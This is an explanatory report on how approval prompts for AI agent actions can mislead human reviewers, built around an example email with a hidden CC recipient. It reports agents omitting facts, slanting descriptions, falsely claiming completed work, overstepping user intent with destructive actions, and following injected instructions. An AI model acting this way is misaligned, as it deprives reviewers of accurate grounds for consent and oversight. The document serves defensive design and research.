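# Designing Approval Prompts for AI Agent Actions So That Reviewers Are Not Misled

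## What an approval request is and who writes its text

An approval request pauses an AI agent until a person allows or refuses its next action. An agent here is a language model that can act through software tools, for instance by sending messages, moving money, editing files or running commands. The approval prompt is the screen on which the person decides. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them used approval at run time. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe the prompt as the main point at which human judgment enters an agent's work.

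The protection an approval request offers depends on the text it shows. A person asked to approve an email may not have watched the agent write it, in which case they know only what the prompt tells them. If the prompt doesn't match the email, the agent sends something they didn't agree to. Designers who want to prevent this aim for consent integrity, which means that the action executed is the one the person saw and approved.

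### From proposal to execution

A language model produces text, so it cannot send an email by itself. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a machine-readable request containing a tool's name and a set of named values (parameters or arguments), such as a recipient, an amount or a file path. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, reads the tool call and carries it out. A developer can therefore add a check to the harness that runs before the action happens.

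The harness first determines whether an action needs approval. Some harnesses use fixed rules for this. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), an environment where coding agents help run scientific workflows, read-only actions and edits inside the user's own workflow and data directories need no approval. A write anywhere else in the user's home directory always triggers a prompt, because it could change the agent's own permission settings. Submitting a workflow also triggers a prompt.

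*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) uses criteria that sort each call by its content into one of three outcomes. The call executes directly if the task or earlier observations specify the recipient, the amount and any other important details, and there is no other obstacle. It goes to a human if the action could be reasonable but something is missing, such as a safety-critical parameter or a clear chain of authority. The criteria require refusal if the action is unacceptable no matter who claims to have authorised it, such as stealing credentials.

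If an action needs approval, the harness stops the agent at the tool call. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal agents, the runtime sends the user a request containing the tool name, the proposed arguments and a "contextual rationale". Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers building agents on its platform, similarly describes a runtime that records the pending method and its arguments and pauses before the tool runs.

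If the person approves the request, the recorded call executes and the agent continues. If the person refuses, the agent in the *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) design receives a structured denial with the approver's reasons, which it can present to the user. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), Amazon Web Services' guidance for designers of such dialogs, recommends cancelling the request if nobody answers and telling the user that nothing ran.

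### An email and its description

Suppose a finance officer asks an agent to send the third-quarter expense summary to Maria Keller, who works for the company's external auditor. The agent finds a spreadsheet, drafts a covering note and proposes the following tool call. (The people and addresses are invented.)

```
{
  "tool": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": ["m.keller@auditor.example"],
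    "cc": ["p.lindqvist@otherfirm.example"],
    "subject": "Q3 expense summary",
    "body": "Dear Maria, please find the Q3 summary attached.",
    "attachments": ["q3_expenses.xlsx"]
  }
}
```

For the approval prompt, the model also writes one line of description:

> Email the third-quarter expense summary to Maria Keller at the external auditor.

The line is fluent and contains nothing false, but it omits that a second person, at a different company, will receive the spreadsheet. The officer named one recipient, so the copy is a material fact that could lead the officer to refuse. Under the criteria in *SAFETY SENTRY*, the call should probably go to a human because the task doesn't specify the second recipient. But asking the human achieves little if the prompt contains only that line. The missing address is in the tool call, under "cc", and whether the officer sees it depends on whether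 the harness displays the tool call and how prominently.

### Who writes the words on the screen

The text of a single approval prompt can come from the model, the tool's maker, the harness, or outside content the agent has read.

In the email example, the model wrote both the tool call and the description. The harness executes the tool call, so a wrong address there sends the email to the wrong place. The harness does not execute the description, so an error there changes only what the officer believes, and the rest of the task may never reveal it.

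A tool's maker names the tool and describes it in general terms before any particular call exists. A prompt titled "Allow send_email?" uses the maker's name for the tool, which is accurate but gives the officer no information about Maria Keller. Makers can also write a whole request. Cloudflare's guide covers a mechanism called elicitation, in which the developer of an outside tool server decides that a call needs more information from the user. The server supplies the message, and the agent's software shows this third-party text to the user and returns the answer.

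The harness supplies fixed wording, buttons, and values copied from the tool call. The model has no control over this text, so the harness is the natural source of the facts in a prompt. Errors in the harness's code can still make those facts wrong. Cloudflare's sample code for an expense approval builds a status message from the real amount, but its list of pending approvals stores the amount as zero and prints that zero as the heading of each request. A comment marks the zero as a placeholder for a value that would come from elsewhere, but a developer who pasted the sample unchanged would put "$0" above every expense.

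Outside content gets into an approval request through the arguments. Whoever saved the attachment q3_expenses.xlsx chose its name, and a subject line may repeat what a stranger typed. A more serious route is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content an agent reads and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) say agents are vulnerable to this because instructions reach the model as data, and data often contains instructions, so the two cannot be kept apart as they are in conventional programs. Hossain and colleagues describe a vendor's note that leads an agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks permission to send to an approved auditor. In the Keller example, either a planted line in an old message or a model error could account for the second address, and the one-line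 description would be the same in both cases.

A finished prompt seldom keeps these contributions separate. One of Cloudscape's sample dialogs contains the question "Allow list_pull_requests?" and a plain-language description of the tool as one that only reads and changes nothing in the repository. The arguments are in an expandable section to keep the dialog compact. The guidance doesn't specify who writes the description. The user would see the same sentence whether it came from the tool's maker, who is in a position to know that nothing changes, or from the model, which may be guessing from the tool's name.

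### Four ways a prompt can mislead

The same email can go wrong in the prompt in four different ways.

| Failure | What the prompt shows | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Email the expense summary to Maria Keller and nobody else." | The call has a second recipient. |
| Omission | "Email the third-quarter expense summary to Maria Keller at the external auditor." | The second recipient is missing. |
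| Slant | "Finish the quarterly reporting: send Maria Keller her summary, with a business contact in copy." | Both recipients appear, but the wording makes disclosure to another company sound like routine. |
| Later change | Every argument, exactly as in the tool call | Someone replaces the spreadsheet after the approval and before the sending. |

A person or program can catch a false statement in an approval request by comparing it with the tool call. An omission contradicts nothing in the call, so to notice it the reviewer must either see the full call or already know which facts should be there. Both failures are common in the reports agents write after finishing a task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs, depending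 on the model, ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The rates may well differ for approval prompts, which request permission before an action, but the results show that a model's account of its own work can mislead through omissions as well as false statements.

Slant is harder to check for because the facts are all present, so comparing the request with the tool call reveals no error. The wording affects how much the reader cares about those facts. People can also reasonably disagree about whether a phrase is slanted, but hardly about whether an address is missing.

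An action can also change after the officer has read an accurate prompt. There may be plenty of time for this, since Cloudflare's workflow approvals can stay open for months. *Agent-First Tool API* stores the complete call as a snapshot and resumes from it after approval, so the parameters cannot change in the meantime. This solves only part of the problem. In the email example, the snapshot would preserve only the attachment's name, and a colleague could still save a different spreadsheet under that name.

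### What products do now

Researchers and companies differ on whether to ask the user. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 systems, proposed between 2024 and 2026, that apply permissions specific to each user of an agent. Only three rely on the user to judge actions as they come up. Twelve reduce what the user has to specify, for example by letting people write rules in ordinary language or by having a model predict suitable permissions from the task.

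Commercial agents request approval far more often. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner examined five of them: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account created for the study and had them draft and send email under each available setting. Four of the five products asked the user to make decisions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode did so for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to turn off the prompts or approve actions in advance. Prompting this often can lead to approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention as prompts multiply. ChatGPT's agent mode, by contrast, offered no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail there without asking, although it needed permission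 to open Gmail in the user's own browser.

When products did not ask the user, they tended to leave the decision to an automatic reviewer, a model that approves actions on the user's behalf. Codex has an explicit setting for this, which is off by default and covers all the tools in a session at once. This was less clear in the Claude chatbot, which offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission. Even with "Needs approval" selected, the chatbot created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the call marked as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour on at least three occasions in June and July and reported it to Anthropic, the maker of Claude, on July 2.

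A draft is a mild action, and the finding may not hold for long because closed products change quickly. But it does point to a problem that no prompt wording can fix. If users have chosen to be asked for approval and see no prompt, they will naturally assume that nothing needed their approval.

Wang and colleagues write that no deployed system trusts a model alone to determine whether an action is safe, which seems at odds with what Michael and Roesner observed. The conflict arises partly because the two studies used different methods. Wang and colleagues catalogued the mechanisms that products ship, using documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports, whereas Michael and Roesner watched what happened to individual actions. A product can have an approval mechanism and still let a model approve a particular draft.

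Wang and colleagues also recorded what the prompts contain. The usual prompt in production systems is a raw command on a single line. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows the raw command by default, which typically only technical users can judge. ChatGPT's Actions feature and the default mode of the agent Manus ask whether to allow the action and give no context. A few systems add an explanation of the risk or start with a summary that can be expanded for more detail. The most detailed displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after an edit, are used for file changes and whole plans.

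Common standards leave most of this to the developer. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a specification for connecting models to outside tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it prescribes no particular form of interaction. An earlier version, the Model Context Protocol (2025), advises developers to ask users to confirm sensitive operations and to show them the tool's inputs first. These are all recommendations, so a product can ignore them and still conform.

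### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will set a firmer duty of human oversight for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these systems and their interfaces must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output.

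The article has no rule specifically about approval prompts or who writes their text. A prompt that hides a recipient seems to conflict with the requirement of correct interpretation, though this is inferred from the article rather than stated in it.

None of this applies yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

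## Why an agent's own description of an action can be wrong

An agent writes its description of an action separately from the tool call, and nothing ensures that the two match. A harness usually rejects a tool call with a missing or malformed argument, but it doesn't check the description this way, so the reviewer can be shown a description that omits an address or names the wrong folder.

Most of the evidence on errors in agents' descriptions of their own actions comes from reports that coding agents write after finishing a task, because researchers can compare these reports with logs of what the agents did. The error rates may differ for approval prompts, but the same model writes both from much the same information.

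### Mistakes about what a command does

A model can be mistaken about what a command will do. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations between developers and coding agents. In one, an agent had to update a pull request, a proposed code change that others review before accepting it. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the project's main repository and reported "Done". But the pull request drew on the contributor's own copy of the project, so the pull request did not change. If the agent had asked for approval first, its description would probably have contained the same mistake, and the developer would have approved an upload to the wrong place.

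An agent can also describe its action correctly but be wrong about its effect. In another conversation, the agent raised a service's default search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every serious finding. The page still requested 100 results at a time, which overrode the new default.

Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from randomly sampled sessions against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, 13.3% misreported an observation such as a count or a test result, and 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation. These shares exclude mistakes that no user noticed, and users may notice a fix that doesn't work more quickly than a wrong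 number.

User complaints give a rough second measure. Of the user-reported failures studied in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% involved an agent misstating the actions it had performed, and 3.1% involved an agent misdescribing its own tools or capabilities, such as whether it could send an email.

Some commands do more than their text indicates. In the working draft *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) gave Claude Code permission to run one exact command that saves a snapshot of a project's files. The project contained a script that ran automatically before each snapshot and added every changed file to it. In 9 of 20 runs, the snapshot included an edit to a notes file that wasn't mentioned in the command. A model describing the command from its text alone would have had no reason to mention that edit.

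### Compression

A one-line description has to leave out most of the tool call. A sensible summary keeps the details that serve the task's purpose, so the description of the Keller email mentions the expense summary and the auditor. But the facts that would make a reviewer refuse are often incidental to that purpose, such as an address in the CC line or a file that a command overwrites, so even a competent summary can omit them.

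In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of mismatch in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They manually classified 432 descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all. Of these, 22.0% omitted significant changes and 45.4% listed changes that the code didn't contain. Omission was the most common problem in refactoring (40.5%), which reorganises code without changing what it does. This may be because refactoring spreads many small edits across a project, which makes it hard to summarise briefly.

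Severe mismatches seem to be rare. Gong and colleagues scored each description from 0 to 1, based on whether its length suited the amount of code changed (30% of the score), whether the file types it mentioned had really changed (40%) and whether its language suited the type of task (30%). Only 406 pull requests (1.7%) scored below the cut-off of 0.61. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. But the score is crude, and it detected only 54.8% of the clear mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also reports that agents' descriptions generally match their edits closely in meaning.

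These findings are compatible with the much higher rate from Yang and colleagues, who counted a report if it contained even one unsupported claim. A similarity score instead measures the description as a whole. The Keller description would score well because it shares a recipient, a subject and an attachment with the email. For someone deciding whether to approve the email, the missing address matters more than the overall resemblance.

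People also leave things out when they describe their own work. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) cites research by Imtiaz and colleagues on commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to their changes. About 44% of the messages omitted either what had changed or why.

### Influence from untrusted content

The model writes the description from the same context as the tool call, including any emails, web pages and files it has read. If a planted instruction leads it to add a recipient to an email, the same instruction can also affect how it describes that email. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) contrasts this with hardware wallets, which are devices for authorising cryptocurrency payments. A wallet shows the payment on its own trusted screen, so compromised software on the owner's computer can't alter what the owner reads. With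 an agent, the component that may be compromised also writes the summary. Security researchers have shown that attackers can forge approval text in coding assistants, and Weng reports that the vendors they notified considered this outside their threat models.

Untrusted content can mislead an agent even when no attacker is involved. If a project's documentation describes a script as a harmless clean-up but the script has since changed, the agent may repeat the outdated description in its approval request.

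Models have become harder to redirect with planted instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the average rate at which the company's flagship model resisted such attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480. These figures come from OpenAI's own automated attacks and measure whether the agent followed the planted instruction, not how accurately it described its actions when an attack succeeded.

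### Training that rewards apparent success

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which makes an output more likely if a grader scores it highly. A grader that relies on the agent's account of its work may reward a convincing account of unfinished work. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found an early form of this problem, in which training on human feedback could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them.

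*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites 2026 work by Højmark and colleagues, which suggests that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, and that this sometimes makes them less honest. Yang and colleagues give an example from Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model learning to predict what an agent's tools would return began adding assurances of success to its predictions. These assurances raised its scores from an automatic judge without making the predictions more accurate.

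Approval requests could create a similar incentive. An agent gets to finish its task when its wording wins approval, so training that rewards finished tasks could favour such wording. This is plausible, but none of these works tested it on approval prompts.

Selective reporting is easier to observe in finished work. In the file-review experiments in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity*, every task was feasible. The prompts put no pressure on the agents to conceal anything and included a request to report how they had scoped their reviews. Yet in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

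The models misreported in very different ways. Claude Opus 5 made an explicit false claim in 59.0% of its incomplete runs and disclosed the gap in the rest. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 9.8% but did not mention the gap in 65.9%. Checking only for false statements would therefore miss most of Grok-4.6's misleading reports.

None of this proves that training caused the misreporting, because an agent that lost track of which files it had opened could write the same report.

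### What developers have found in their own models

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* cites investigations, including one by Chowdhury and colleagues in 2025, that found agents claiming to have taken actions they never took. Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its Claude 5 system cards and acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents (helper agents that do part of the work) without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour it found when people used GPT-5.6 for coding.

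The trade publication Forkast describes two cases from the GPT-5.6 system card. In one, the model edited a research draft to present an equation as computed and verified when it was neither. In the other, it ran a destructive clean-up on three virtual machines that the user hadn't named. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.6 has a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Reviewers most need an accurate description when an agent does this.

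In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how the model reported its work. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports an interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described two faults. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even if that might be unsafe. In the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, Jain described the first fault more mildly, as a problem with "how it communicates back to the user" about its work. The two faults are worse together, because users see fewer approval requests and have less reason to trust the ones they do see.

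Jain compared the model with its predecessor, so her account shows a decline in accurate reporting but not how often users would have received a false report. Earlier that month, however, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Accurate reporting evidently doesn't improve with every new version, so an approval prompt that depends on it could get worse after a model update.

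OpenAI plans to look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. This will work only if the graders can distinguish accurate reports from those that are merely convincing.

### A direct measurement of approval descriptions

Only one study appears to have measured approval descriptions directly, and it was small. When the model in Claude Code proposes a shell command, it also writes a description for the approval prompt. Wang set tasks that led the model to touch a particular file, then automatically checked whether the description named the file. The description omitted the file's name in 2 of 20 runs.

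That is a rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8% to 30.1%. Even this range may be too narrow, because it assumes the runs were independent, but summaries of earlier sessions had leaked into later ones. Wang also tested only one model in one version of Claude Code.

Matching words in this way can't show whether a description misled anyone. "Show the latest meeting notes" would fail because it omits the file's name, though it may be clear without it. "Check q3_expenses.xlsx" would pass even if the command deleted the file. A similar test on the Keller email would find Maria Keller's name in the description but miss the second recipient.

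Wang ran Claude Code without its interactive interface, so no reviewer read the descriptions or made a decision before the commands ran. Wang therefore calls the measure a proxy and leaves a study with human readers to future work. A low rate of missing file names doesn't show how wording affects people. Wang's approval token binds an approval to the exact call, but it can't correct a misleading description.

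### The case for keeping the description

If a designer responded to these problems by showing only the tool call, the prompt would no longer state the purpose of the action. The Keller call contains addresses, a subject and a file name, but none of its arguments gives the reason for the email. The officer knows the reason because they asked for the email. But twenty steps into a longer task, an agent might ask to change the permissions on a shared folder, and the user's original request wouldn't explain why. The model chose that step, so the prompt can only get the reason from the model's own text.

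Research on code review supports keeping the agent's stated reason in the prompt. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* cites work by Li and colleagues, who found that a missing reason is associated with more defects and a lower chance of acceptance. Most of that research covers messages written by human programmers, so its results may not hold for agents. A stated reason is also harder to verify than a recipient, because the tool call contains nothing to compare it with. The reviewer has to judge whether the reason fits what they asked the agent to do.

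Descriptions also help people who can't read the raw commands that production prompts usually show. A finance officer may not recognise `rm -r ~/Reports/2025`, but will understand "Delete the 2025 reports folder and everything in it." Without the description, the officer can only approve a command they don't understand or refuse work that may be safe.

Software can also check a description. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a work report with the agent's records. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model caught only 59.71% when the researchers just asked it to find unfaithful claims. A check before approval would have fewer records to use, since the action hasn't run, but it could still compare the Keller description with the tool call and flag the second recipient.

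In Weng's design, separate software works out the facts from the real action, and the agent's own description appears only as "untrusted, clearly labeled text".

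## How wording and explanations sway the reviewer

An agent's description can influence the reviewer's decision even if the prompt labels it as untrusted, because the text is still on the screen. Even a description with no false statements can lead the reviewer to approve a bad action, because its slant can make refusing seem unnecessary or likely to cause problems.

### The same email in two versions

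Suppose that the finance officer, when asking for the expense summary to go to Maria Keller, mentioned that the audit meeting is on Friday. The agent could describe its email in a reassuring way:

> I'm ready to complete the Q3 hand-over you asked for. This routine email sends the expense summary (q3_expenses.xlsx) to Maria Keller at the external auditor in good time for Friday's audit meeting, with p.lindqvist@otherfirm.example in copy.

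It could also describe the email plainly:

> This email sends q3_expenses.xlsx to p.lindqvist@otherfirm.example (cc) and to Maria Keller at the external auditor. You asked to send the Q3 expense summary to Maria Keller. The audit meeting is on Friday.

Both versions name the same file, recipients, request and meeting. In the plain version, the officer reads the unfamiliar address first and then the instruction it doesn't fit. In the reassuring version, the address comes last, after several reasons to approve.

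The word "routine" reassures the officer and encourages them to treat this request like the ones they normally approve. No check can prove the word false, because nothing in the tool call determines whether an email is routine. The phrase "in good time for Friday's audit meeting" adds urgency. The date is true, but it gives the officer a reason to skip a check that would take a few seconds.

The reassuring version applies "You asked for" to the whole "hand-over", although the officer asked only for the email to Maria Keller, so they may think they have already agreed to the copy as well. That version also explains why Maria Keller needs the file but not why anyone else does. "Ready to complete" sounds confident, even if the agent guessed the second recipient from an old message.

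Banning these phrases would remove some useful information. A deadline can matter, and a reminder of the original request helps an officer who has since moved on to other work. No experiment appears to have isolated the effects of urgency, claimed consent or the order of facts in approval prompts, so the two versions illustrate a risk of unknown size. Researchers have measured related effects in experiments on advice and debate.

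### Calm, informative text is persuasive

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested whether explanations can preserve people's trust in wrong answers. The 205 participants each saw 40 exam-style questions, with an AI's answer and a short explanation for each one. Thirty of the answers were wrong, and their explanations defended them. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for each rating.

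Participants relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In these cases, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. Participants who relied on their own knowledge were better at telling the two apart, averaging 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones. They trusted wrong answers more on hard questions than on easy ones.

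The study measured trust in exam answers, and nobody in it approved an action. But reviewers of agent actions also differ in how much they know. The finance officer knows who should receive the summary and can check the description against that. For a step like the shared-folder change, the officer may have only the agent's explanation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with unusually persuasive people in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

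The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a conversation about a neutral topic, and the AI systems moved it by a further 4.6 points. In a separate experiment, an AI raised more for a charity than professional canvassers did. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote an average of 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message lengths and writing speeds, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate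 claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at telling when a persuader was inaccurate. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had made things up.

An approval prompt gives an agent much less room to persuade than these conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. The officer is also deciding about one email, whereas the participants were reconsidering a political opinion. The results still suggest a reason to limit the length of an agent's rationale, because ten supporting points may win approval through their number alone. A limit would only reduce the problem, because the restricted AI still moved opinion by nearly 10 points. Short descriptions also tend to omit facts.

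Confident wording seems to matter less than the amount of information. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its advantage. Fan and colleagues likewise found that people generally trusted neutral explanations more than flattering or emotional ones.

By contrast, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with successful persuasion in conversations about reasoning questions. Flattery may work better in conversation because an assistant can praise something the person has just said, while flattery in a fixed explanation is generic. The finding is also only a correlation, as assistants may have flattered people who were already changing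 their minds. Filtering flattery and enthusiasm out of approval prompts might help a little, but it would leave the calm, detailed rationale that people in the other two studies found convincing.

### How rarely people notice a deceptive agent

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice problems in the output of an agent working for them. Each of the 303 participants, recruited online, completed three of nine tasks with an agent's help, such as choosing a job candidate, answering emails or booking travel. In every task, the researchers misled the agent so that its work harmed the participant's interests. Afterwards they asked whether the participant had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the output.

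When the only protection was a notice at the start, 8.6% of participants answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% could also describe what had gone wrong. Before the tasks, 75.3% of all participants were confident they could spot problems with AI. Technical professionals did no better than other people under the same notice (6.8% against 9.6%).

The paper's text gives group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 participants for the three types of warning, but its tables give 183, 60 and 60. The overall rate of noticing, 14.1%, fits only the group sizes in the tables. The tables also show that 85 people, or 28% of the sample, noticed something, so the lower percentages are probably rates per task.

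Li and colleagues measured whether participants noticed something suspicious, which doesn't determine whether they would approve an action. A reviewer can refuse an email because they don't recognise the address, without suspecting the agent, or can notice something odd and approve the action anyway. Participants also judged finished work, whereas an approval prompt interrupts reviewers to ask about one action. That interruption may help, but the low rates of noticing suggest that designers shouldn't rely on reviewers to become suspicious unaided.

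### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Many designers expect an explanation to expose a bad proposal, because weak reasons should make a reader trust the conclusion less. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They received recommended answers from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some participants saw only the recommendation and the AI's confidence in it, while others also saw an explanation.

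People working with the AI did better than either the AI alone or people alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance. The explanations made participants more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy often rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

This result is worrying for approval prompts. If most of an agent's proposals are sound, explanations that increase acceptance will save time and cause few visible problems, but most of the harm will come from the few proposals the reviewer should have refused.

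Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people do not inevitably rely too much on explained advice, but weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. Explanations in earlier experiments often made checking no easier. For example, a person estimating a meal's calories from a photograph might receive a list of ingredients with a calorie estimate for each. Checking that list takes about as much work as estimating the total, so the person might as well accept the answer.

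Their five experiments, with 731 participants in total, used mazes, which let them vary how hard the task was and how hard the explanation was to understand. On easy mazes, participants accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations, as earlier work would predict. On harder mazes, where an explanation saved more effort, they accepted fewer wrong answers when they had one. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money.

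The two sets of findings are compatible if some explanations are easier to check than others. In a maze, a person can trace a suggested route to see whether it reaches the exit, but an argument about a logic question may take as long to check as the question takes to answer. This could also be why Fan and colleagues found that participants trusted wrong answers more on hard questions, where they had prose explanations and no quick way to test them.

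An approval prompt can contain both kinds of explanation. The officer can check "This email has two recipients, and your request named one" in seconds by looking at the address lines and their own instruction. "Lindqvist is supporting the audit" may be true, but the officer would have to ask a colleague to find out. Statements that are quick to check should work like the easier explanations in the maze experiments. Bansal and colleagues' findings apply more directly to reasons that the officer can judge only by plausibility.

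Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues later tested explanations written by a language model in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). They preregistered their hypotheses and divided 320 participants equally among eight conditions. Participants used personal details to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which came with no explanation, a neutral one, a mildly persuasive one or an extremely persuasive one, depending on the condition.

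The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but they affected how often people followed the prediction. Only the neutral explanation clearly increased it. The mildly persuasive one had a similar but weaker effect, and reliance was lower still with the extreme version, perhaps because participants distrusted its exaggerated language. So removing slanted wording from a rationale may not make its influence harmless.

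In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues separated correct predictions from wrong ones. People who saw only a prediction followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. Explanations made people less discriminating, because they increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones. The researchers didn't design these explanations to be easy to check, so the result supports Bansal and colleagues without contradicting the maze experiments. Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues, in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

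All these experiments asked people to choose between answers, whereas a reviewer decides whether to approve an action the agent has already prepared. Acceptance could be more likely here than in an advice task, because agreeing takes one click and refusing delays work the reviewer wanted done. But the reviewer can often check the proposal against a tool call and their own instructions, which participants in most advice experiments could not do.

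Hossain and colleagues observed actual approval decisions, and their results fit the view that checkable facts help reviewers. Reviewers approved 55.0% of unsafe proposals when they saw only a short description, and 43.3% when they also saw the exact arguments. Only 20 reviewers saw each version of the prompt, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Asking for a judgment first

A designer can also use cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a decision before they can accept advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first or by making them wait for the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues tested several such measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced overreliance significantly more than simply giving people explanations did.

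In the email example, the prompt could first show the recipients and the attachment, ask the officer for a provisional decision, and only then show the agent's reasons. That way, the officer would see the second address before reading the agent's claim that the email is routine.

This protection has drawbacks. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of the experiment, cognitive forcing also reduced reliance on correct advice. For an agent, the equivalent would be refusing legitimate actions. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so users might well switch off such a feature if they could. The benefits went mostly to people who enjoy demanding thought, so reviewers who habitually avoid effort would gain less, although they may need the help more.

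A persuasive explanation may also change a reviewer's early judgment. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants answered 30 reasoning questions and rated their confidence before discussing five of the questions with an assistant. In the version without feedback, an assistant that had consistently argued for wrong answers persuaded participants 48% of the time on the question where they had been least confident, compared with 38% for a consistently correct assistant. No group skipped the initial answers, so the result shows that answering first can fail when people are unsure, not that it is useless. An officer who knows that one person should receive the email is better placed to resist a misleading explanation.

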